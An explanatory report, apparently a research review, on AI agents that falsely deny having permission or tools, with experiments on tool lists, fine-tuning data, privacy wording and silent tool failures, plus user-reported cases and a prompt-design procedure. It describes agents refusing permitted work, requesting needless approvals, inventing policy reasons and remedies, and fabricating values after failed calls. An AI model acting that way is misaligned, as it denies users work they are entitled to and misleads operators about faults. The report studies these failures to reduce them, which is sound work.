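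The agents' first messages mentioned approval about as often with either sentence, so the new sentence seems to have changed what they concluded about approval, not whether they thought about it. The effect was much larger in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-8B. In the 60-template test, needless requests fell from 192 to 18 for gpt-oss-20b and from 293 to 160 for Qwen3-8B.

This is good evidence that a vague permission sentence can make small models more hesitant than they need to be. But the replacement is still a rule, and the figures above count requests for permission, not claims that permission was lacking. Chu also checked the summaries that agents write so that a fresh run can take over when the context fills up, looking for false restrictions, such as a statement that an allowed action needs approval. These are wrong claims about permission, though the agent writes them for its own later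 use and not for a user. In the 60-template test, the new sentence cut the share of summaries with a false restriction, as confirmed by two AI readers, from 1.8% to 0.3%. The new sentence was true only because the rules or the request named every required approval. Chu warns that if an operator hasn't written down all the requirements, the sentence could suppress necessary requests.

Another part of the study did tell agents the actual permission. Chu took 39 summaries that wrongly added a restriction and ran the next stage four times with each version of the text. The agent asked for confirmation in 121 of 156 runs with the wrong sentence in place, 106 with neutral filler instead, and 27 with the true permission instead. The system prompt contained "Some actions need approval." in all these runs, so the last two figures roughly compare a vague rule alone with the same rule plus the actual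 permission. In exploratory tests of larger models, gpt-oss-120b asked in 44 of 60 runs with filler and 1 of 60 with the true permission, while Qwen3-235B asked in 50 of 72 and 4 of 72.

The true sentence also told the agent which target it was allowed to write to, and most of the requests had been about a target that wasn't allowed. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the agent learning the right target rather than learning that it needed no approval. In an earlier set of 148 runs, stating the permission raised the number of runs with a rule violation from 8 to 18.

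Zhang and colleagues also compared stating a rule with spelling out what it implied. Their project brief included the rule that each step is done once. With only the brief and the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of ten-step projects without an error. Adding an accurate checklist of finished and unfinished steps raised this to 55%, and a line at each request stating what to do about that step raised it to 84%. A version of the model that reasons before each reply scored 80%, 80% and 88% in the same three conditions, so the wording mattered much less for it. In a follow-up test, the non-reasoning model repeated a finished step in 21% of replies when the user mentioned the step again. Putting the checklist in the system prompt did not change that figure, but a line with the user's message saying not to redo the step cut it to 1%. These errors mostly came from doing too much, and nobody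 has shown that the same wording helps equally with false denials, where the agent does too little.

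## How tool lists and training push models towards denial

An agent can refuse a request even when its prompt contains no permission rule to misread. In a September 2026 experiment, several models stopped answering questions they could otherwise answer when their tool list included a tool they didn't need. In an October experiment, researchers trained a small model on public examples of tool use, and it began to say it lacked tools it had just been given.

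### The same question with and without a tool

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, a question whose answer is the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. The model answered correctly. When they gave it a tool for looking up the current weather and asked again, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

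The experiment used 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, and each subject had one tool. One question in each pair, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?", needed the tool. The other, such as "Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?", was on the same subject, but the model could answer it from memory and the tool was not meant to help. The tools for other subjects converted currencies, computed definite integrals or looked up records of species.

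Each model answered the same from-memory question once without the tool and once with it, with no instruction to use or avoid it. The run without the tool is the matched control, because it shows whether the model could answer the question at all.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
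| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. General ability doesn't explain which models got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its correct answers, while GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small model, lost almost none.

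Needless tool calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's failures. It failed on 76.6% of the questions and called the tool on only 7.8%, so it must have failed without a call on at least 68.8%. The same subtraction gives at least 21.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 8.4% for Pro, so the published totals don't show whether most of Pro's failures came with a call. Grok called the tool on 16% of the questions and got every one right, so a needless call doesn't always spoil the answer.

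Studies of irrelevant tools have mostly counted needless calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models made them 19.8% of the time on average. Flash-Lite would look like one of the better models by that count alone, even though it failed on three questions in four.

### A tool's scope mistaken for a limit

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. A model whose only tool looks up the weather might conclude that all other requests are outside its job. Flash-Lite's reply about the anemometer fits this reading well, because the model described itself as something that only provides weather information and didn't say it was unsure of the answer.

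They also point out that the losses were worst where the tool's function was closest to the question. The median model answered only 37% of the questions on indefinite integrals when it had a tool for definite ones. This evidence is weaker, because measurement had the highest median, 91%, and its tool, a unit converter, seems just as close to a question like "How many metres are in one kilometre?" The converter could even answer that question, although the tool was supposed to be no help.

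The experiment scored only whether each answer was correct. Nobody has reported how many of the 1,056 answers that went from right to wrong when the tool appeared were claims of inability rather than plain mistakes.

Flash-Lite's reply also isn't strictly a false denial, since the model denied that it could answer a question, not that it could use a tool. Either way, the model turns the user away for no good reason, and here the tool list alone was enough to cause that. If schedule_job were the scheduling assistant's only tool, the assistant might tell a user who asked about time zones that it can only schedule jobs. The experiment doesn't show whether the same misreading can make an agent deny that it can use a tool on its list.

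### Llama's different failure

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, called the unneeded tool in 76% of trials and failed to answer in 62%, so it did both in at least 38%. Flash-Lite mostly didn't call the tool but still failed to answer, while Llama often tried to use the tool for a task the tool couldn't do.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) proposes that models tend to call an irrelevant tool when the details in the question fit the tool's parameters. If a user asks about a PlayStation game and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games, the game's title and the user's region still fit the tool's fields, so the model calls it. Llama might have treated "What is the capital of Australia?" the same way, since a place-lookup tool has an obvious field for "Australia".

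Llama also had trouble with the questions that did need the tool. It called the tool every time but answered correctly only 35% of the time, so knowing when to call wasn't its only problem. An investigator can tell Llama's failure from Flash-Lite's by checking the call log, which usually contains a call after Llama's failure but not after Flash-Lite's.

### Whether using the tool first helps

In another condition, the model used the tool successfully for the question that needed it, then answered the from-memory question in the same conversation. Llama's score with the tool present rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, and Flash-Lite's rose from 23.4% to 39.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 3.4 points and Pro's by 2.4.

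After the earlier tool call, the models regained 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 others that they had kept until then. Paturi and colleagues attribute these changes to the earlier call. However, each model answered each question only once per condition, and some answers would probably have changed on a plain repeat. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 81 answers and regained 64, and Pro lost 86 and regained 74, gaps small enough that they could easily be due to chance. Llama lost 31 and regained 165, which chance can't plausibly explain.

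### An instruction that tools don't limit the model

The team then added an instruction to the system prompt and repeated the whole experiment. It tells the model that tools are optional and provide only certain outside information, and that having them doesn't restrict its general knowledge or the questions it may answer. The model should call a tool only when the question needs that information, and should otherwise answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing or forcing the question into the tool's format. (The paper calls this a one-sentence instruction, but it runs to four.)

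The instruction had these effects:

| Model | From-memory questions answered correctly | Tool used when needed | Tool questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |
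| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% | 86.0% → 85.4% |

Llama improved the most on the from-memory questions, by 45.6 points. Flash-Lite improved by 41 points but still failed on more than a third of them. Gains this large from a few sentences about scope support the idea that the models had misunderstood what the tool's presence meant. But they don't show which sentence helped, and the direct order to answer instead of refusing might have worked without the explanation.

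GPT-OSS 20B had almost nothing to gain and lost the most. It used the tool for only 72.4% of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered fewer of those questions correctly, but it called the tool as often as before, so something else must have caused the drop. Flash-Lite and Llama, by contrast, did much better on those questions.

An operator could reasonably try this instruction if an agent refuses questions that it should answer from memory. It is riskier for an agent that wrongly says it can't schedule a job, because that agent needs to use its tool more and the instruction describes tools as optional.

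### How much weight the experiment can bear

Each subject had only one tool, whereas a working agent may have dozens. A model might infer that it is a narrow weather service if its only tool is for weather, but not if it has forty others. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) gave models extra functions in tasks that took several calls to solve. Irrelevant functions that shared variables with the needed ones hurt the performance of every model tested. The effect of irrelevant functions without shared variables depended on the model, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them and GPT-5 did better. The study measured success at making calls, so it can't show whether a longer tool list makes denials more or less common.

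Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition and reported no confidence intervals. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) was stricter, running each question ten times without tools and counting the tool as unnecessary only if the model was right every time. A stricter control would hardly affect Flash-Lite's 76-point drop in Paturi and colleagues' study, but it would help in judging the changes of two or three points in their other results.

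Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. The questions had short, checkable answers, which limits favouritism, and bias towards Gemini models would have made their losses look smaller. Counting denials would be harder for a model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a judge that couldn't see the tool's declaration marked refusals as unfaithful when the model had truthfully said the tool didn't provide the requested field. A human checked ten of these labels and confirmed none. A judge of false denials therefore needs the tool list as well as the reply.

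### A model that learned to deny its tools

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the evaluation organisation METR, separated ethical refusals from "ability refusals", in which a model falsely says it can't do a certain kind of action. Training is one way a model can pick up this habit.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) wanted small models to use tools efficiently and carefully, for example by asking before they delete anything. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. They used 5,976 examples from a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and 15,001 from three public collections of tool-use conversations.

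The training raised the model's success rate on office tasks of the kinds it had practised from 52.6% to 99.4%. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the tuned model on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool calling. One part has 400 prompts, each with a single Python function that suits the request. The original model called the function on all 400, but the tuned model answered 374 without calling it. In 255 of those answers, it said that it didn't have access to the tool it had been given. In most of the others, it worked out the answer in prose.

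Those 255 answers are false denials. A permission rule can't explain them, because the original model received the same prompts.

### Where the denials came from

About 780 of the conversations sampled from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic, one of the public collections, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", which Kovalenko and Redchych call refusal templates. Some of these refusals may have been accurate because the right tool was missing from the original conversation. But fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the assistant's replies, and this model learned to refuse in the same way when the tool was available.

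The 780 conversations made up less than 4% of the training examples. Other examples may have had the same effect. About 16% of all examples opened without a tool call, and one kind of office task included an arithmetic question answered in prose. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model learned to refuse anything that looked like a request for a computation. The office tests didn't reveal this because every task in them either needed a tool or was plainly off-topic.

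They then cleaned the data and trained the original model again. The filter dropped 1,751 public conversations that contained refusal templates, limited conversations that opened without a call to 5% of each public source, and removed the arithmetic question. The new model called the function on all 400 prompts. On the benchmark's wider set of author-written prompts, accuracy was 88.0% for the original model, 31.4% after training on the unfiltered data and 84.8% after training on the filtered data. Because the filter made three changes, the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from the templates alone. However, the wording of the 255 denials strongly suggests that the templates contributed.

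### The correct refusals that disappeared

The filter also made the model worse at declining to make a call when none of the offered functions fits. The benchmark has 240 prompts that test this.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Made no call when it should have called (of 400) | Made no call when no function fitted (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 213 |
| Tuned on unfiltered data | 374 | 230 |
| Tuned on filtered data | 0 | 180 |
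| Filtered data plus missing-tool examples | 0 | 180 |
| Filtered data plus near-miss examples | 0 | 215 |

The unfiltered model made few calls of any kind, and the benchmark credits any answer without one, so its 230 is not evidence of good judgement. The filtered model declined 33 fewer of these prompts than the original. In the failures that Kovalenko and Redchych sampled, it picked the function closest in topic and made up any missing arguments. For example, it called an internal rate of return tool when a user asked for the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when another asked for compound interest.

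Every public conversation left in the filtered data contained a tool call. The filter had removed correct refusals to use a tool along with the wrong ones, so the model never saw a request for which a tool looked suitable but wasn't.

Their first repair added office tasks in which the needed tool was missing and the model had to say so. That didn't help on these prompts, where a plausible function is always available. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) builds its test in a similar way, by removing the tools a task depends on and checking whether the agent stops. The failed repair suggests that a model could do well on such a test and still call a tool that is nearly right but can't do the job.

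The second repair used 1,500 near-miss examples, in which the offered tools were on the right topic but couldn't serve the request. The model then declined 215 of the 240 prompts and still called the function on all 400 of the others. But in a simulated online shop with tools it hadn't seen in training, it paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times across 547 tasks. The model trained on the filtered data alone did so 24 times, and the original model 7 times.

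Training directly against refusals removed false denials, but also most of the true ones. Kovalenko and Redchych trained the filtered model on pairs of replies to the same request, one a correct call and the other a stock refusal, to teach it to avoid the refusal. The share of unsuitable prompts it declined fell to 36%.

### What this means for other small models

The collapse on unfiltered data comes from one training run on one model, and Kovalenko and Redchych didn't repeat that run on other models. They trained only a small set of added weights, leaving the original ones unchanged. They did test the filtered data on three more models, with mixed results. Qwen3-1.7B became much worse at declining unsuitable prompts, dropping from 81% to 35%, while Falcon3-3B hardly changed.

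Adding the missing-tool examples cut Falcon3-3B's calls in the online shop from 6.20 per task to 0.01. The model had learned from examples of correct declining in one setting, and then almost never called an unfamiliar tool in another. The paper doesn't report what the model told the user instead, so its replies may or may not have been false denials.

Small tuned models can also make the opposite mistake. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a version of a Tamil-language model that made needless tool calls for 176 of 209 opening messages, including a Wikipedia search for "hi". The developers couldn't show that the training examples alone were responsible.

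If a fine-tuned model denies having access to a tool on its list, and the prompt gives it no reason to, running the same request on the original model is an easy next step. If only the fine-tuned model does this, the training data is worth searching for stock refusals.

### No direct test on models from 2026

Neither experiment's main results include a model released in 2026. No published study seems to have repeated either experiment on a newer model, though several have compared newer models with and without tools for other reasons.

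*ReVision* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, both with and without tools for search, web pages and Python. With tools, the model was more accurate on all six benchmarks, but it got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for three GPT-6 models, including Astra, the largest. Both studies measure accuracy, so someone would still have to read the failed answers to find out whether the models ever claimed to be unable to do something.

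*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a similar design to the study by Paturi and colleagues. Its models include Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its prompts with and without a tool differ only in the line that describes the tool. But it tests whether models trust a search tool too much, which is a different problem from refusing to answer because a tool is present.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. The two models declined to answer 1.4% of the time with an ordinary search tool and 3.2% of the time when the tool refused. For a group of older or smaller models (Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3), the rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. The two newer Claude models evidently tended to answer anyway, which might make false denials less likely too. But declining was the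 right response to these questions, so the test can't show how often they decline wrongly.

The two experiments therefore establish possible causes, but they don't measure how often any current agent makes false denials. Even among the six models that Paturi and colleagues tested, the change in correct answers ranged from a 76-point loss to a slight gain. An operator can't safely assume that a newer model does or doesn't have the problem, and would have to run the comparison on the model the agent uses.

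## Invented reasons and invented remedies

A false denial often comes with an explanation. An agent that wrongly declines to schedule a job may add that company policy forbids it, or that the user's account doesn't include scheduling. If no such policy or limit exists, the agent has given an invented reason. It may also suggest a fix, such as asking an administrator for access. If the user already has access, that suggestion is an invented remedy. These additions can waste more of the user's time than the denial itself, because they lead the user to try to solve a problem that doesn't exist.

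Two studies from 2026 counted the reasons agents invented after calling a tool and getting nothing usable back. No study seems to have counted invented remedies, so the evidence for those is a handful of user reports.

### What makes a refusal unfaithful

Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the agent calls the right tool but gets back garbled characters. The agent should say that the account service returned an unreadable value. If it instead says "I am not able to access account balances," *Fabrication After Tool Failure* classes the reply as an unfaithful refusal, in which the agent withholds the answer and blames a policy, permission, safety or capability limit that neither the tool's result nor its description supports. Looking up balances is the tool's described purpose, so the claimed limit doesn't exist.

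The agent was right not to give a balance, since it didn't have one, but its explanation was false. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent should have declined will find nothing wrong with the reply.

### A privacy reason from a privacy instruction

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes the rest of its reply, by producing text that fits the prompt and the conversation. An error message such as "database timed out" gives it a true explanation to repeat. When the result is empty, the system prompt may be the only text that gives reasons for refusing a request. If those reasons are privacy and security, a privacy explanation will fit well.

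In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested whether general wording about privacy has this effect. The experiment used 12 tool stubs (small stand-ins for real business tools) that looked up things like customer profiles, medical records, contracts, account balances and stock levels. Singh wrote 30 routine requests for them, such as "Pull the allergy history for patient PAT_2290."

Every tool failed silently, returning a success status code with one of four useless results: an empty list, a null value, an unknown error code where the data should have been, or a record containing only an ID. Four models handled each request with each kind of failure, for a total of 480 runs. Neither the system prompt nor any tool description mentioned privacy, authorization or policy. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sorted the replies into honest reports, fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

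With this neutral prompt, the judge found one unfaithful refusal in 396 valid replies. More than half of the replies were fabrications, in which the agent presented the failure as a finding, for example by saying that a customer had no profile data. (That label is debatable for the empty list, which in many real systems does mean that there are no records.)

Singh then repeated the experiment after adding instructions to the system prompt to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" and not to share "restricted, confidential, or unauthorized information". Unfaithful refusals rose to 15 of 380 valid replies, or 3.95%. When asked for a patient's allergies, one agent said it couldn't access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols". Another said a contract's termination clause was unavailable because of "privacy and data security concerns". Both agents had requested the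 record and received an unusable result.

Nine of the 15 false reasons involved the medical-records tool, although only two of the 30 requests used it. The rest involved contracts, customer profiles and staff records, and none involved financial or stock tools. Singh says the nine came from both GPT models. If none came from the Llama models, the GPT models gave a false reason in 9 of their 16 medical-records runs, far above the overall rate of 4%.

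### How firm the increase is

Singh describes the change as a 15.6-fold increase, but that figure depends on the single case under the neutral prompt. That case was a reply from Llama 3.3 70B that the task exceeded "the limitations of the functions I have been given". Singh's definition covers only policy, privacy, legal and authorization reasons, and this is an invented capability limit, so under that definition the count rose from none to 15. An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, though nine of the cases came from the same two requests repeated with different models and failures.

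Singh also excluded many runs. Under the neutral prompt, 84 of the 480 ended in a loop or an invalid tool call, and the totals imply that another 100 were excluded under the privacy prompt. Nearly all of these were Llama runs. Singh writes that the GPT models had no exclusions under the neutral prompt, but the results table lists only 117 of 120 runs for GPT-4o-mini. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the increase appears even when the GPT models are counted separately, from 0 of 237 replies to 10 of 240.

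The judge's labels seem reasonably sound. A person who read the 16 unfaithful refusals without seeing the labels agreed with the judge on 15. The same person found one unfaithful refusal among 16 other replies that the judge had classified differently, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

A bigger limitation is that the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) all date from 2024. Singh leaves newer models to future work.

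The instruction not to share restricted or confidential information is a permission rule with an open condition, much like "Only the owner may schedule jobs". It doesn't say which records are confidential or who may see them. The agents decided that themselves, mostly for medical records, which people commonly treat as confidential. Because the prompt did contain a rule, Singh faults the claim that it applied to a particular record.

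The agents may only have been careful with medical data, but Singh reports no runs that test this by keeping the same privacy wording and having the tool return the full record. If the agents still withheld the allergies in such runs, the privacy wording would be a real cause of the refusal, even if they applied it too broadly. If they handed the allergies over, privacy would clearly have been an excuse for the empty result.

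Singh also says that the privacy wording led models to give false policy reasons where they would otherwise have fabricated a result. The paper doesn't break down the other 365 replies under the privacy prompt, so some of the 15 may have replaced honest reports instead.

### Silent failures and open errors

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* used a larger set of requests and some tools that explicitly reported errors. Each request was for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank balance or flight status. The harness forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool on its first turn, allowed further calls on the next two, and then required an answer. Every call in a run returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help.

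The main analysis covers the 688 of 1,024 requests that asked for something the tool was described as providing. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each reply using the tool's description.

The researchers call a reply dishonest if it either fabricates a value or gives an unfaithful reason for withholding one. Subtracting the fabrications from the dishonest replies therefore leaves the unfaithful refusals:

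| System prompt | Dishonest replies | Fabricated values | Unfaithful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.17% | 8.43% | 1.74% (12 of 688) |
| Deployment | 14.10% | 13.95% | 0.15% (1 of 688) |
| Stricter deployment | 12.06% | 12.06% | 0 |
| Prompt shipped with smolagents | 12.06% | 12.06% | 0 |

Unlike the neutral prompt, the deployment prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. With that instruction, the model invented fewer reasons but stated more values that it didn't have. An operator who counted only unfaithful refusals would think the model was more honest under the deployment prompt.

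Invented reasons were therefore rare in this study, as they were under Singh's neutral prompt. The small counts also depend on a judge from the same model family as the agent. The researchers dropped a second judge because it never labelled anything an unfaithful refusal.

The rate of dishonest replies depended most on whether the tool reported its failure. When the tool returned a server error or a timeout, the deployment prompt produced no dishonest replies in 172 runs, and none of the four prompts in the table produced more than 1 in 86 for either kind of error. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, the rate varied with what it returned. The rate was highest when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, with 45.3% of replies under the deployment prompt being dishonest. Since that prompt produced only one unfaithful refusal in total, almost all of those replies must have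 stated a value, either an invented one or the placeholder itself.

The researchers' explanation is that an open error identifies what went wrong, while after a silent failure the model has to work it out. The error also gives the model something true to report. Without one, the model has been told to answer and often has no instructions for when it can't. The researchers read the prompts shipped with nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

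An open error may not affect every model the same way. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 nearly always answered even when the search tool returned an explicit refusal. An instruction in the prompt had more effect than the tool's refusal, raising the rate at which they declined questions to 17.3%. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, declined less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers 94% of the time. The study doesn't show whether any of these models would invent a reason for declining.

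### False reasons after a call and without one

In both tool-failure studies, the agent called the tool but got no usable data. An agent that then said it wasn't authorized was wrong, because nothing had blocked its access. But these studies measure false explanations of failed calls, not denials made without trying the tool. The scheduling assistant turned the owner away without calling its tool, so something other than a failed call led it to decline.

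The rates therefore can't be applied to agents whose tools work. Singh's 4% doesn't mean that such an agent, with privacy wording in its prompt, will wrongly refuse one request in 25. Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuned model did deny having access to its tools without calling them, but the likely cause was its training data.

The same process could plausibly supply a reason in both situations. An agent that hasn't called the tool has no result to report, but it can still cite policies and modes from its prompt. The Cursor agents that cited Ask mode or Plan mode were probably repeating a false statement in their prompts, which is easier to fix than an invented reason. Nobody seems to have measured how often an agent invents a reason without trying the tool.

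### What a false reason costs

The reason an agent gives largely determines what the user does next. If the Monday sales report fails because the database returned nothing, and the agent says so, the user contacts whoever runs the database. If the agent says instead that the sales figures are confidential, the user requests access they already have. Whoever handles that request will find nothing wrong with the account, and next Monday's report will fail too because the database is still broken.

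The operator can be misled as well. In Singh's experiment the failed calls all returned the code for success, so a monitor that watches for error codes would have raised no alarm. The reply looks like an agent following a privacy policy, which is what the operator wanted. Singh describes this as safety-aligned behaviour on the surface that masks faults in the infrastructure underneath. (Singh proposes a keyword check to catch such replies, and the other study proposes a status line that the agent must print.)

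Even if operators notice the refusals, the false reason can still lead them to the wrong fix. A hospital that sees its agent refusing to provide allergy histories on privacy grounds might loosen the privacy instructions. That could stop the false explanations, but staff still wouldn't get the allergy histories, and the agent would be less careful with the records it can read.

### Remedies that users have reported

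The cases below are anecdotes from Cursor's user forum. They show that agents sometimes ask for needless steps, but not how often. Nobody in these threads posted a log of the gate's decisions, so the evidence that a step was needless is indirect.

The simplest case is in *Chat thinks it's in Ask mode when it's actually in Agent mode*, from October 2025. The user started a chat in Ask mode and then switched to Agent mode. The agent refused to edit files and told the user to paste the code in by hand and to switch to Agent mode, which was already selected. The advice would have been right in Ask mode, and Cursor's staff suspected that the chat had kept the Ask mode context after the switch.

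In *Transition from Plan to Build mode*, a report on a version of Cursor from December 2025, the user finished a plan and clicked "Build", the button meant to start the work. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, replied that it couldn't start because plan mode was still active. It said it hadn't received a particular tag marking the end of plan mode, and asked the user to switch Cursor to "execute mode" and resend the request so that the message would include the tag.

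That user wrote a custom command that inserts the tag into the chat. klntsky, in *"Plan mode is active"*, reported the same refusal with Agent mode selected. A member of Cursor's staff replied that "the agent is right" and that typing the tag should let the user carry on. So the agent hadn't made the tag up, and typing it probably worked. But if typing it was enough, the tag most likely just signaled a different mode to the model, and edits would have worked without it. Alternatively, Cursor's software may read the tag and unlock editing.

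The custom command used as a workaround presents the tag as if it came from the system, and it would presumably work just as well if plan mode were really on and the user had forgotten. If no gate blocks edits in plan mode, the command removes the only thing that keeps the agent from editing.

A second user in klntsky's thread faced several demands in a row. The agent first said that it couldn't find the project's task list and asked where the list should be, in keeping with the user's rule that it update the list before touching any code. The user gave a path, which the agent rejected, and then pasted in the whole plan. The agent then said that it was still in Plan mode and needed the tag before it could start coding. The question about the task list was reasonable and the demand for the tag was probably needless, but the user had no easy way to tell the difference.

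Users also try remedies the agent never suggested. In *Agent mode still behaves as Ask mode after reinstalling Cursor*, from January 2026, a user restarted the program and then did a clean reinstall, but the agent still said it was in Ask mode. Cursor's staff again suspected a mismatch between the interface and the system prompt, and asked the user to check a project file for stray instructions, try another project and start a new chat. Two months later, in *Cursor is in Ask mode even though Agent Mode is selected*, another user switched to Ask mode and back without success. Starting a new chat fixed the problem, but the user lost the context from the old one.

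### When asking an administrator is the right step

Sending a user to an administrator is good advice if the tool really is restricted. Gumloop, a company whose software runs agents and automated workflows, lets organizations limit which tools each role may use. When a role doesn't include a tool, the call returns an error saying that the tool "is restricted for your permission group". According to Gumloop's *I See "Tool Is Restricted for Your Permission Group"* (May 2026), the user has to ask an administrator to add the tool to the role. Reconnecting the tool doesn't help. An agent that passes on the error and that advice is right about both the reason and the remedy. Gumloop also warns that the run may still show as successful, so here too the run's status isn't enough to tell what happened.

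Ordinary software can also suggest a useless remedy, as OpenClaw did in a case where the denial was true. When the Codi-E developer tried to restore OpenClaw's scheduling tool by adding it to an allow list, OpenClaw logged a warning that recommended a different setting, `alsoAllow`. The developer used it, and the configuration loaded without errors or warnings, but the tool was still missing. According to Codi-E Blog, `alsoAllow` controls the allow list, while a separate owner check was removing the tool.

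No published case seems to show an agent sending a user to an administrator for a permission the user already had, or to a setting that didn't exist. The example that follows is therefore made up, but both errors seem likely enough to be worth checking for.

### An invented remedy in the scheduling example

The owner asks for the sales figures every Monday at eight. The gate is open. The system prompt says that only the owner may schedule jobs and that the assistant must protect company data, but it doesn't say who has logged in. The assistant answers without calling its tool:

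> Scheduling is restricted under our data security policy. Please ask your administrator to turn on Scheduled Jobs in your account settings.

The first sentence contains a false denial and an invented reason. The company restricts scheduling to the owner, but no data security policy stops this owner from using it. The second sentence contains two invented remedies. The owner doesn't need anyone's approval, and the account settings have no such option.

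The owner looks through the settings, finds nothing and asks the IT department for help. Someone there sees that the account already has the right permission, but gives it a broader role just in case. The owner starts a new chat and asks again. This time the assistant calls the tool and schedules the job.

Everyone will probably credit the new role with the fix, although the permission check would have allowed the call before the change too. The assistant might have made the call because it was a new chat, or because a model can answer the same request differently on another try. The owner's account now has privileges it doesn't need, and the prompt that caused the refusal hasn't changed, so the refusal may well come back. A test call as the owner would have shown IT that no permission was missing.

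If a colleague had received the same reply, the denial would have been true, but the reason and the remedy would still have been wrong. The colleague would have looked for a setting that doesn't exist, when the useful step was to ask the owner to schedule the report.

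## Writing the current permission state into the prompt

The scheduling assistant refused its owner's request because its prompt lacked one fact that the harness already had. The fix is to have the harness determine what the current user may do and write that into the prompt. Paturi and colleagues tried a broader instruction that told models tools are optional, and it made one model skip tools it needed. A line stating the current permission is narrower because it only describes access to a particular tool.

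### How Codex describes its permissions

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, has a sandbox that restricts which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. It also has an approval policy that determines when a person must approve a command before it runs. An earlier version of the system prompt explained every possible setting for both and referred the model to a separate message for the active ones. The model had to find the active settings in that message and look up their meanings in the system prompt.

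On January 12, 2026, OpenAI made a code change titled "Assemble sandbox/approval/network prompts dynamically". A single builder now generates a permissions message from the current sandbox and approval policies. The harness sends this message when a session starts and whenever either policy changes. The code change also removed these settings from a second message that used to repeat them, so the two messages can't contradict each other.

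In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, engineer Bolin (2026) says the message contains the file and network limits, instructions on when to ask for approval, and a list of the folders Codex may write to. Codex sends it under the "developer" role, which carries more weight with the model than anything the user types. The sandbox it describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

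An earlier version of the prompt described one sandbox mode with the sentence "You can write to files in this folder, but not outside it". OpenAI later changed the second half to "Editing files in other directories requires approval." A model that followed the old sentence might have declined an edit that the user would have approved with a keypress. The record of the edit includes no reason for it and no figures on refusals, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that the method works.

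### The procedure

1. Run the gate's own check for this user and this session, and keep the decision and the reason. The prompt line should come from the code that will decide the call.
2. Take each tool that is closed for the whole session off the tool list. If users are likely to ask for it anyway, add a line saying that it is closed and giving the true reason.
3. Write one line for each remaining gate, with the tool, its state, the scope of that state and the next step. If a gate covers a dozen tools, one line will do for all of them.
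4. Delete or amend every older sentence about the same permission, including those in project files and tool descriptions.
5. When the decision changes, send a new line before the model's next reply and say that it replaces the old one.
6. Leave the gate running in the harness.

If the permission state in the prompt comes from a separate check, it can differ from the result of the check that controls the tools. During OpenClaw's Telegram fault, the harness correctly identified the owner at first, but the scheduling tool was still missing. A prompt line based on that first identification would have wrongly listed scheduling jobs as something the agent could do.

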